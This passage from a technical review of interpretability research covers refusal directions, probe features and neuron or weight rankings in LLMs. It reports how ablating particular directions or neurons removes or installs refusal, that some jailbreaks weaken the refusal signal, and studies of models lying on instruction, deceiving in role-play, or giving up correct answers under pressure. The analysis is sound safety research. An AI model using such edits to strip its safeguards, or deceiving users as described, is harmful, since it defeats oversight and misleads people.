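They ranked the features once by the size of *w*·*dᵢ*, which measures alignment with the probe, and once by the average size of the metric's gradient with respect to *fᵢ*. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.10. The top 200 features in each ranking included 22 that appeared in both, well above the two or three expected by chance but only 11% of each list.

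Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 features by subtracting *fᵢdᵢ* for each. The last column shows the shift relative to the probe's original output.

| What they ablated | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
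| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A smaller disturbance does not explain the fewer flips, since removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the other set. The model still replied "True" or "False" in every case.

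However, the features chosen by alignment and activation together changed both the probe's output and the model's answers more than any other set, and flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The results therefore do not show that features important to the probe are generally unimportant to the model. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the problem is ranking features by probe weights alone. A feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active, in which case subtracting *fᵢdᵢ* removes almost nothing.

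The gradient ranking has the same weakness, since gradient magnitude does not reflect how active a feature is. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that features high in both rankings work well because they are active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity.

Features high in both rankings also had a smaller advantage on new data. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, ablating these features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones.

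These features don't control honesty either. Ablating them flipped the model's answers on 90 of 800 test statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Most flips would go that way in any case because the intact model had answered "True" 710 times, though Tiwari and colleagues treat the pattern as a sign of consistent causal control. The ablation flipped 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, so it made the model more inclined to answer "False". It did not make the model more truthful, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

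A second experiment used a probe for code that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones. It failed at an earlier step, because the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal in Qwen3-8B. Ablating the selected features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the real ones. Researchers therefore need to check that the features contain the probe's signal before interpreting an ablation.

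Probes with similar accuracy can rely on largely different features. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes on the truth task, with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the unpenalized and most heavily penalized probes shared only about four of their 30 most important features (a Jaccard overlap of 0.07).

### The refusal direction and the choice of its layer

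Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each layer *l* and each position *i* after the end of the user's request:

*r*(*l*, *i*) = average *h*(*l*, *i*) on harmful requests − average *h*(*l*, *i*) on harmless requests.

These positions hold the chat template's markers for the start of the model's turn. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction per model stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

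The formula gives many candidates, 160 for a model with 32 layers and five template tokens, and most of them separate harmful from harmless requests well. Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among them by intervening on the model. They ablated each candidate on harmful requests and measured how strongly the model still tended to refuse, then added it on harmless requests and measured how much refusal it induced. They also used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless requests.

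The selected direction was the candidate that left the least refusal after ablation, provided that adding it made refusal more likely than not and that the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. Candidates from the last fifth of the layers were excluded because a direction there could work just by blocking the words that open a refusal.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, show why separability is a poor substitute. They followed a similar procedure on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, computing the directions from 484 harmful and 484 harmless prompts and using 16 of each for the interventions. They measured separation with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

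| Layer | Separation (*d*) | Harmful prompts still refused after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.31 | 81% | 69% | 0.115 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 50% | 44% | 0.032 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 44% | 88% | 0.079 |
| 7 | 2.49 | 56% | 81% | 0.143 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 6% | 0% | 0.050 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0% | 88% | 0.053 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0% | 94% | 0.038 |
| 11 | 2.27 | 19% | 38% | 0.044 |

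Layer 7 had the highest separation, but ablating its direction still left the model refusing more than half of the harmful prompts, so the direction failed the test of necessity. It largely passed the test of sufficiency, since adding it induced refusal. Intervening at layer 7 also disturbed the model's other predictions more than Arditi and colleagues' limit allows. At layer 8, ablation stopped nearly all refusals but addition caused none. Only layers 9 and 10 did well on both tests.

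Separation hardly varied across these layers, with *d* between 2.27 and 2.49. These values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.95 to 0.96 if the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance. Over the same layers, the share of harmful prompts still refused ranged from 0% to 81%.

The choice of layer 10 over layer 9 is much less certain, because their induced refusals differ by only one prompt out of 16. Habibi and colleagues also subtracted 2.1 times the activation's component along the direction, whereas ordinary ablation subtracts it once. A component of 5 therefore became −5.5 instead of 0. This reverses the signal and may stop refusals that simple removal would leave in place.

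Choosing a layer by its separability can still work. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) chose layer 11 of its model this way, mistakenly attributing the rule to Arditi and colleagues. Ablating the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But separability alone could not have predicted that result, and it does not show whether another layer would have done better.

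### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Arditi and colleagues' formula contrasts harmful and harmless requests rather than refused and accepted ones. In most datasets, models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and accept nearly all the harmless ones, so a probe trained on either contrast will also do well on the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two using harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that models refused.

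At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers, activations for the accepted harmful requests instead resembled those for accepted harmless ones. The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model will refuse at the second, a few tokens later.

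The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarly low value of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, and *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

However, a low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they have separate functions, because very different directions can have the same effect. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B along two directions with a cosine of 0.16 to 0.25, depending on how he fitted one of them, and each made the model open with refusal words. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests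 and refusing harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues' intervention is more informative. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they devised a task in which harmfulness and refusal call for opposite words. They described a user's request to the model, such as wanting to make a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

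The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal, since "Certainly" normally opens a compliant answer. The second is harder to interpret. When the user wanted to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", so the direction may promote "No" whatever the question is. That could hide a change in the model's judgment. In reply to a reader's question about this task, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

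This separation helps explain how a model can comply with a request that is represented as harmful in its activations. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector based on that signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

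*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) draws a similar distinction for languages with little training data, where models often comply with requests they would refuse in English.

In at least one model, the harmfulness direction does not influence refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model on English and several Indian languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer (absolute cosine at most 0.10). When the harmfulness direction was added at layer 10, its effect faded before the output. Harmfulness was also only weakly readable in this model (peak *d* of 0.95), so the direction may capture it less well than the directions in Zhao and colleagues' models do.

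### When probes do find causal directions

Good probes often find directions that affect behavior. Removing Tiwari and colleagues' whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, even though many of the features most aligned with it had little effect. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide or self-harm. The directions still predicted when models would refuse to engage with people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Removing the direction reduced those refusals in the two models they intervened on, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, but the responses did not reliably become safer and sometimes became riskier.

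One difference between successful and unsuccessful cases is what the label describes. A probe for upcoming refusals targets something the network must compute, because the model has to determine how its answer begins before it writes the first word. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, and the model need not represent it. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that pushing activations along the refusal probe's direction changed how the model began its answers, while pushing along the correctness probe's direction had no comparable effect.

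Two probes for the same label can also differ in their effects. Kazei trained one refusal probe on the final activation before the model's last normalization step and another on the same activation after it. The probes were 88.9% and 89.4% accurate, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.49. He then added each direction to the activation before normalization, on questions the model had answered wrongly. The first probe's direction changed the opening token to one that begins a refusal in 41% of held-out cases, and the second probe's direction did so in 92%.

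The weaker probe was therefore the one trained on the activation that the intervention changed. According to Kazei, the other probe did better because the normalized activation is only one matrix multiplication away from the output scores. A direction optimized to raise the scores of refusal openers needed an even smaller push. This suggests that a direction's effect depends more on how well it aligns with the directions the output layer uses to compute scores than on how well it separates the classes.

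Because the direction was close to the output, however, it controlled little beyond the first word. In the main experiment, about a third of the answers that Kazei pushed toward refusal ended as refusals. The rest opened like a refusal and then answered the question. Forcing the model to begin with the refusal opener, without changing any activation, produced refusals at about the same rate. Arditi and colleagues' exclusion of late layers helps avoid this kind of result.

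Training can also determine whether a readable direction has an effect. *harmfulness directions in olmo* took directions from different stages of the OLMo model's training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects, while those from any stage of chat training worked much better. The model apparently represents something about harmfulness before it learns to use that information, and chat training may also change the representation.

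Researchers can test a direction by changing the prompt instead of editing activations. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) used a refusal direction to score every word in the vocabulary by how far it moves the model toward refusal. In all eight models they tested, inserting words they had not used to find the direction raised refusals in line with the words' scores. Replacing the highest-scoring word in a prompt with a low-scoring synonym made the model answer more often, and the size of the increase followed the size of the shift along the direction.

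Pushing activations along the direction also raised or lowered refusal, with larger pushes having larger effects. It worked better than pushing along random directions or directions that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Agreement between these two tests is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy. The same standard applies to probes for sycophancy and lying, and to attention heads that researchers choose for steering because probes trained on them are accurate.

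## Neurons and weights behind refusal

Many neurons, heads and weights write to the refusal direction. Researchers have tried to find which matter most, partly so that engineers can protect those weights during further training.

### Early rankings of safety weights and heads

In 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues scored every individual weight of a chat model for its importance to refusal. They borrowed two scores from pruning, the practice of shrinking a model by deleting weights:

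SNIP = |*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*|

Wanda = |*w*| × ‖*x*‖

Here *w* is the weight, *L* is the loss on a refusal to a harmful request, and *x* is the input that the weight multiplies, collected over all the prompts. SNIP applies gradient times activation to a weight, so it estimates how the loss would change if the weight were zero. Wanda uses no gradient and estimates how the matrix's output would change.

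Many weights that score high on harmful requests matter for all text. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on harmless requests and kept those that ranked high only for harmful ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this filtering step and describes it as a common choice.

In 2024, Zhou, Yu and colleagues ranked attention heads by ablation. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a single head in that study made harmful answers 16 times as common. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), by contrast, zeroing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models. The two experiments used different models and ranked the heads differently, and other heads may have compensated for the missing ones.

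Chen, Wang and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with the same model before that training. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes their score for each neuron as the average absolute difference between its activations in the two models on harmful requests. Intervening on about 5% of the neurons restored most of the safety behavior. However, the score requires both versions of the model, and a neuron's activation can change for reasons unrelated to refusal.

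Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, explain what the gradient-based scores assume. If *S* measures how safe the model's answers are, a small change to the weights changes it by approximately

Δ*S* ≈ Σ (∂*S*/∂*wᵢ*) × Δ*wᵢ*.

Ranking weights by the gradient alone assumes that every weight changes by the same amount. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, as SNIP does, assumes that large weights change more. Qi and colleagues instead multiply the gradient by a standard deviation representing how much the weight is likely to vary. They also replace the loss with the probability that the whole answer is safe, as estimated by a separate judge model.

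One experiment added random noise to the 1% of weights that each score ranked highest. In Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 15% to 59% with the new score, to between 29% and 38% with four earlier scores, including SNIP and Wanda, and to only 16% with randomly chosen weights. The new score changes both the multiplier and the measure of safety, so the comparison does not show which change helped. The random weights were also spread over the whole model, while the new score's top weights lie mostly in the middle layers, so part of its advantage over random weights may come from the choice of layers.

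### Whether repeated searches find the same weights

If refusal has a fixed location in the weights, a method should find the same place with any set of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues tested this by running each method on ten datasets of harmful prompts and dividing the number of components selected on all ten by the number selected on at least one. They repeated the calculation after removing components that the same method rated important on harmless requests.

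| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without general-purpose components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small add-on matrices used for fine-tuning | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| SafeLayer | A block of layers | No unique block found | – |

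The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several selection thresholds. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reliably identify a stable safety region.

However, overlap across ten sets is a much stricter measure than overlap between two. Suppose 80% of every selection is a core common to all ten, and the other 20% is unique to each dataset. Any two selections then share 80% of their members, but the ten-way overlap is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29. SNIP's lowest values are therefore compatible with a large stable core.

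The large drop in the last column is a bigger problem for the idea of a safety region, because it suggests that many of the components that recur across datasets also serve ordinary requests. The remaining components depend more on the prompts. For SNIP and Wanda, selections based on single categories of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, overlapped more when their prompts were closer in meaning (correlation of 0.51 to 0.77). For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, nine of the ten datasets came from one source. Adding the dataset from the other source last reduced the overlap by 24%, compared with 3% when the last dataset added came from the shared source.

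*NeST* (2026) reports much higher stability for neurons selected with a probe. The Jaccard overlap averaged 77% between training runs with different random seeds and was over 90% between two datasets for most models. These overlaps are between pairs of selections, so they do not directly contradict the ten-way results.

Reproducible selections can still be wrong. *Tripwire* (2026) points out that when a probe has far more neurons than training prompts, many sets of weights fit the labels equally well. The usual penalty on large weights makes training settle on one of these sets, so the probe may select nearly the same neurons each time whether or not the model uses them to refuse. *Tripwire* also objects that this kind of selection does not separate safety-specific neurons from generally important ones.

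*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) assumes that which neurons are identified as refusal neurons depends on the data. It computes them separately for each model and describes them as the dominant pathway for the current model state, dataset and objective, rather than as a fixed list.

### Comparing ways to select weight rows

Li and colleagues compared each method with itself, while Eswar and colleagues compared seven rankings of weight rows with one another under the same intervention. The rankings were based on random scores, average weight size, a version of Wanda summed over each row, average activation, LRP, IG, and a consensus that averages the LRP and IG ranks.

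Their test on ordinary text, which deletes the 30% of rows that a method ranks least important, had already shown that a stable ranking can be a bad one. In the most extreme case, Wanda's rankings from 8 and 128 text samples correlated at 0.9998, yet deleting the rows it ranked lowest raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from 11 to about 360,000.

The same test also reveals a weakness in LRP. Eswar and colleagues built layer-matched random controls for both LRP and IG.

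| Rows deleted | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LRP's choice | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| IG's choice | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as IG | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Consensus choice | 66 | 187 |

For IG, the choice of rows within a layer made a large difference. LRP's rows did only slightly more damage than random rows from the same layers, so its success on this test came from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus ranking, which hides the difference between IG and LRP.

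### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

For refusal, Eswar and colleagues tested LRP, IG, the consensus ranking, average activation and random rows. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that match in form, with the refusal gap as the metric *m*. Either attribution method gives each row *i* a signed relevance *Rᵢ*, which is negative if the row lowers *m* and so promotes compliance. They keep only the negative part and average it over the prompts of each kind:

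*Iᵢ* = average of max(−*Rᵢ*, 0).

They convert these averages into percentile ranks within each layer, from 0 to 1, and subtract:

*Cᵢ* = rank of *Iᵢ* on harmful prompts − rank of *Iᵢ* on harmless prompts.

Finally, they subtract a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text:

score = *Cᵢ* − λ × rank of the row's importance for ordinary text.

Suppose one row ranks at 0.95 for promoting compliance on harmful prompts, 0.30 on harmless prompts, and 0.40 for ordinary text. With λ = 0.5, its score is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. A row that promotes compliance on every prompt, with ranks of 0.99 on harmful prompts and 0.97 on harmless ones, scores at most 0.02.

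Zeroing the highest-scoring rows made Llama-3.1-8B refuse much more often. With rows chosen by LRP, IG or the consensus ranking, it refused 82% to 95% of harmful prompts about hate and crime, while the unedited model refused 49% of those about hate. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 2 to 4 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Eswar and colleagues used the refusal rates they report to choose the best of 36 settings for each case.

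Zeroing rows with high average activation had the opposite effect, reducing refusals of hate prompts from 49% to 12%. Eswar and colleagues suggest that some of these rows support refusal.

For LRP, they also compared the selected rows with layer-matched random ones. The last two columns of the table show side effects of the LRP edit. The unedited model wrongly refused about 30% of harmless prompts that sound harmful and solved 51% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

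| Type of harm | Rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused, LRP rows | Harmful prompts refused, random rows | Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts refused | Mathematics accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 78% | 22 points |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 88% | 32 points |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 68% | 28 points |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 62% | 51 points |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 68% | 51 points |

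The LRP rows beat the control by 46 to 77 percentage points, which is good evidence that the effect depends on more than the choice of layers. The size of the advantage is less certain, because only the LRP selection avoids rows that matter to ordinary text. On hate prompts, the control lowered the refusal rate from 49% to 27%, so the rate under the LRP edit was 54 points above the control but only about 33 above the unedited model. On medical and legal prompts, zeroing a random 10% of rows may have damaged the model too much for it to write anything that counts as a refusal. Random rows with similar importance for ordinary text would make a fairer control.

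The edit is also less selective than the results on the matched harmless prompts suggest. Across all the attribution edits on this model, refusals of the harmful-sounding prompts rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime lowered mathematics accuracy by 22 to 34 points, and those that zeroed 10% of rows reduced it to zero.

The zeroed rows had promoted compliance. Suppose that on some prompt, refusal components contribute +4 to the gap and compliance components contribute −6, so the gap is −2 and the model complies. Zeroing compliance rows that contribute −3 raises the gap to +1, and the model refuses. The components that contribute the +4 are unchanged, and the experiment doesn't show where they are. Zeroing these rows is therefore enough to produce refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that the model stores refusal in them.

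### Different rows with the same effect

Refusal could be installed using either LRP or IG, but the two methods selected very different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was 3% to 6% for every type of harm in all four models tested, compared with about 0.5% between LRP's rows and a random selection. The methods agreed much more on which rows a model can do without. When both chose the least important 30% of rows on ordinary text, the overlap in Llama-3.1-8B was about 50%, compared with 18% expected by chance.

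The choice of method can affect what gets selected more than the type of harm does. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's selections for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 45%, whereas the LRP and IG selections for hate had an overlap of 5%.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can install it. The evidence fits this view but does not rule out a small core of rows common to those sets. For hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, each method's top 1% of rows (roughly 13,800) have a Jaccard overlap of 6%, so the two methods share about 1,500 rows, 11 times as many as expected by chance. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the others, would show which ones account for the edits' effect. The top-1% overlap also does not exactly describe the sets that worked best for hate, because those edits zeroed 2% of rows with LRP and 0.5% with IG.

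The two methods also favored different layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where 44% of LRP's top rows for hate were in the last third of the network and 40% of IG's were in the first third. In Qwen3-8B, both methods favored early layers.

IG installed more refusal than the other method in nine of ten comparisons on two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method installed more in five of ten.

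Eswar and colleagues also describe refusal as concentrated in MLP blocks, but the concentration is mild. Their evidence is that 78% of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B belong to the two matrices that compute neuron activations, but those matrices contain 67% of all the rows in the ranking. In Qwen3-8B, the figures are 69% and 63%.

### A neuron score that uses no gradients

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank MLP neurons instead of weight rows. Their method starts from the refusal gap *F*, which they write as a linear function of the final activation *h*:

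*F* = *d*·*h* + *b*.

The vector *d* comes from the output matrix. It is the average of the rows for the refusal tokens minus the average of the rows for the compliance tokens. If *vₙ* is the vector that neuron *n* writes to the residual stream for each unit of activation, the neuron's direct influence on the gap is

*cₙ* = *d*·*vₙ*.

Liu and colleagues run the model on a harmful prompt and on an altered copy of the prompt, and record the neuron's activation *aₙ* in each. The score is

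*Iₙ* = *cₙ* × (*aₙ* on the altered copy − *aₙ* on the original).

If *cₙ* is 0.5 and the activation falls from 4 to 1, the score is −1.5, so the neuron's direct contribution to refusal fell by 1.5. A neuron gets a large score only if it responds to the alteration and writes in a direction that affects the gap.

This is close to attribution patching, with *cₙ* in place of the gradient. The gradient includes every path from the neuron to the output, whereas *cₙ* includes only the direct path and ignores the final normalization. Using *cₙ* avoids the backward pass but probably favors neurons near the output, because few later layers can change their effect. In Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-scoring neurons were in roughly the last fifth of the layers.

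Finding neurons in a model's last layers is weak evidence that they are specific to refusal. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected neurons by how much their average activation differed between two sets of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the 200 neurons that best separated harmful from harmless requests were in the last three layers. The same was true of 87% of the neurons selected for a task about capital cities and 83% of those selected for subject-verb agreement.

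Ablating the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to select them and by 57% on 200 other harmful prompts. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When Liu and colleagues patched the selected neurons' values from harmful prompts into six harmless prompts, the model refused all six.

### Gradient scores against the neuron score

Liu and colleagues also compared their ranking with three gradient scores on six models. They ablated the top 10 or top 50 neurons from each ranking and measured the change in the refusal gap. A negative change means the model leaned less toward refusal, so the most negative change marks the ranking whose neurons supported refusal most.

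| Model | Neurons ablated | Gradient | Gradient × activation | IG | Perturbation probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 10 | +31.6% | +13.4% | −2.1% | +4.5% |
| | 50 | −31.6% | −29.6% | −29.8% | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | −10.0% | −37.4% | −40.7% | −56.2% |
| | 50 | −51.7% | −45.1% | −37.5% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | −5.5% | −27.6% | −31.5% | −26.4% |
| | 50 | −37.4% | −46.7% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
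| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | −12.6% | −37.8% | −48.5% | −50.7% |
| | 50 | −40.8% | −54.6% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | −18.7% | +15.1% | +4.5% | +3.6% |
| | 50 | −20.8% | −40.3% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | −12.1% | −25.2% | −22.2% | −10.7% |
| | 50 | −38.2% | −41.5% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

In Qwen3.5-2B, removing the ten neurons with the largest gradients raised the refusal gap by 31.6%. As a group, these neurons had been suppressing refusal. A ranking by gradient size cannot distinguish them from neurons that support refusal, because both kinds can have large gradients.

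Liu and colleagues say that their signed score avoids this problem, but removing the ten neurons it ranked highest raised the gap by 4.5% in the same model and by 3.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. One reason may be that they combine scores from different prompts as a root mean square, which discards the sign. The final ranking can therefore still mix neurons that support refusal with neurons that oppose it.

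They also describe perturbation probing as better on Qwen models and gradients as better on Llama models. The table supports the claim about Llama models, but Qwen3-4B is the only Qwen model on which perturbation probing did better at both neuron counts. With 50 neurons, IG had the largest effect on four of the six models. Its average reduction was 48%, compared with 45% for perturbation probing, 43% for gradient times activation and 37% for the gradient alone.

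The rankings for ten neurons are much less reliable, because two figures for the same method differ widely. On Qwen3-4B, ablating the top ten neurons from perturbation probing lowered the gap by 56.2% in this comparison, but by only 1.8% on the 200 harmful prompts that Liu and colleagues had not used to select neurons. Ablating 20 neurons lowered it by 39.7% on those prompts.

In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the selected neurons had no effect on the refusal gap. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, and in models that do this, the simple formula for *cₙ* scores some early neurons too high. The ablation may therefore have had no effect either because the neurons were poorly selected or because the model has no refusal neurons.

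### Refusal wording and refusal

Liu and colleagues tested whether the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B control refusal, as the reduction in the gap suggests. They ablated the neurons and classified the model's full answers to 520 harmful requests. The form of the answer changed in about 80% of cases, but only three answers complied, and all three included disclaimers.

In 296 cases, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning. Before the ablation, for example, it opened its answer to a request about hacking by saying that it was unable to assist. Afterward, it opened by saying that hacking is illegal and described the legal consequences, still without giving instructions. The answer no longer began with "I'm", and because the gap compares the scores of typical opening words, this change of phrasing appeared as a large loss of refusal.

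The neurons therefore carry a template for refusing, and the first-token metric could not distinguish this template from the decision to withhold help. When Liu and colleagues defined the gap with an entirely different refusal token, only about 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same, which suggests that the score measures the choice of word at least as much as the behavior.

However, the figure of three in 520 may understate the harm. Another 96 answers were unclear, and some began the kind of article or story the user had requested before changing course. Counting all the unclear answers as compliance would raise the rate from 0.6% to 19%. In a separate test in the same paper, answers to 12 of 14 previously refused prompts were labelled compliant after the same kind of ablation. That test used short outputs, and a looser definition of compliance that includes warnings could explain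 much of the gap between the two results. Without consistent labels, there is strong evidence that the neurons affect wording but weaker evidence that they have almost no effect on compliance.

The template also varies with the topic. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, 66% of the top 50 neurons were the same, but the highest-scoring neuron for general refusal was not in the top 500. Ablating the general refusal neurons made seven answers to suicide-related prompts more firmly worded as refusals.

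Herring and colleagues found a similar difference between two measures of the same ablation. When they ablated 0.1% of MLP activations, refusals counted by a keyword classifier fell by more than half in six of eight chat models. A language model that rated the content of the answers recorded much smaller changes, averaging 6% for Llama models and 31% for Qwen models. Many answers without the usual refusal phrases therefore probably gave little harmful help.

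Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the wording of Gemma-2-9B's refusals while mostly preserving them. The model usually declines questions about itself, such as requests for its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), by describing itself as a language model. When the researchers added the direction that separates harmful from ordinary requests, the model still declined more than 80% of the time but used the language of safety instead. Words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 under random directions of the same size.

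They also ablated 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with these questions about the model. Refusals fell from 100% to 35% according to a phrase-based classifier, but compliance, which a judge rated from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, within the margin of error. Ablating features associated with harmful requests raised compliance on those requests by 0.85. Some components therefore affect what the model discloses as well as how it words a refusal, though each test used only 10 to 20 prompts.

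In Kazei's steering experiments, a model showed the opposite mismatch, opening with refusal words and then answering the question. Because an opening can mislead in either direction, researchers need to judge complete answers, with separate categories for refusals, warnings, partial help and full compliance.

The same problem affects the refusals that Eswar and colleagues installed. They selected rows using refusal openers and counted refusals with a classifier that is sensitive to phrasing, so a model that had learned only to sound like it was refusing could pass both steps. They consider this unlikely because the edits also increased refusals on a benchmark with 45 other categories of harm. But the same classifier scored that benchmark, so the result shows that the refusal wording carries over to new topics but doesn't show that the model withholds the harmful content.

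## Honesty, deception and sycophancy

Honesty is harder to pin down than refusal, because several different behaviors can lead to the same false answer.

### Four behaviors and their metrics

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have the fact wrong, or it may be following an instruction in the prompt to lie. It may be playing a role in which lying is to its advantage. Or it may have answered "Canberra" at first and then changed its answer when the user objected.

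Stating truths is a matter of accuracy, and the usual metric is the probability of the correct answer. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define hallucination as 1 minus this probability. For lying on instruction, they compute the same quantity after telling the model to lie:

P(lying) = 1 − P(correct answer | instruction to lie).

A high lying value indicates a lie only if the model knows the answer. The main experiment on attention heads therefore used only questions with hallucination below 0.1 and lying above 0.9.

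*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) studies models that choose to deceive without being instructed to. It puts them in roles where deception is advantageous, such as a used-car seller who knows about an oil leak. The rules of each task determine which actions count as deceptive, so no human has to label them, but the resulting labels can be too broad. In a maze task, any recommended move off the shortest path counts as deception, even if the model only misread the map.

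Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, test whether a model gives way, meaning that it abandons a correct answer under pressure. They ask the model a trivia question, object to its answer, and have another model judge which answer it finally commits to. They call a change from right to wrong a flip. In Qwen2.5-7B, objections flipped 18.3% of correct answers but also corrected 19.4% of wrong ones.

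### Lying on instruction

Early work on honesty relied on probes. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along a linear direction in a model's activations, and Li, Patel and colleagues showed that shifting activations during generation could make a model's answers more truthful. That same year, Campbell, Ren and Guo used patching to trace lying under instruction to 46 attention heads in five layers of Llama-2-70B.

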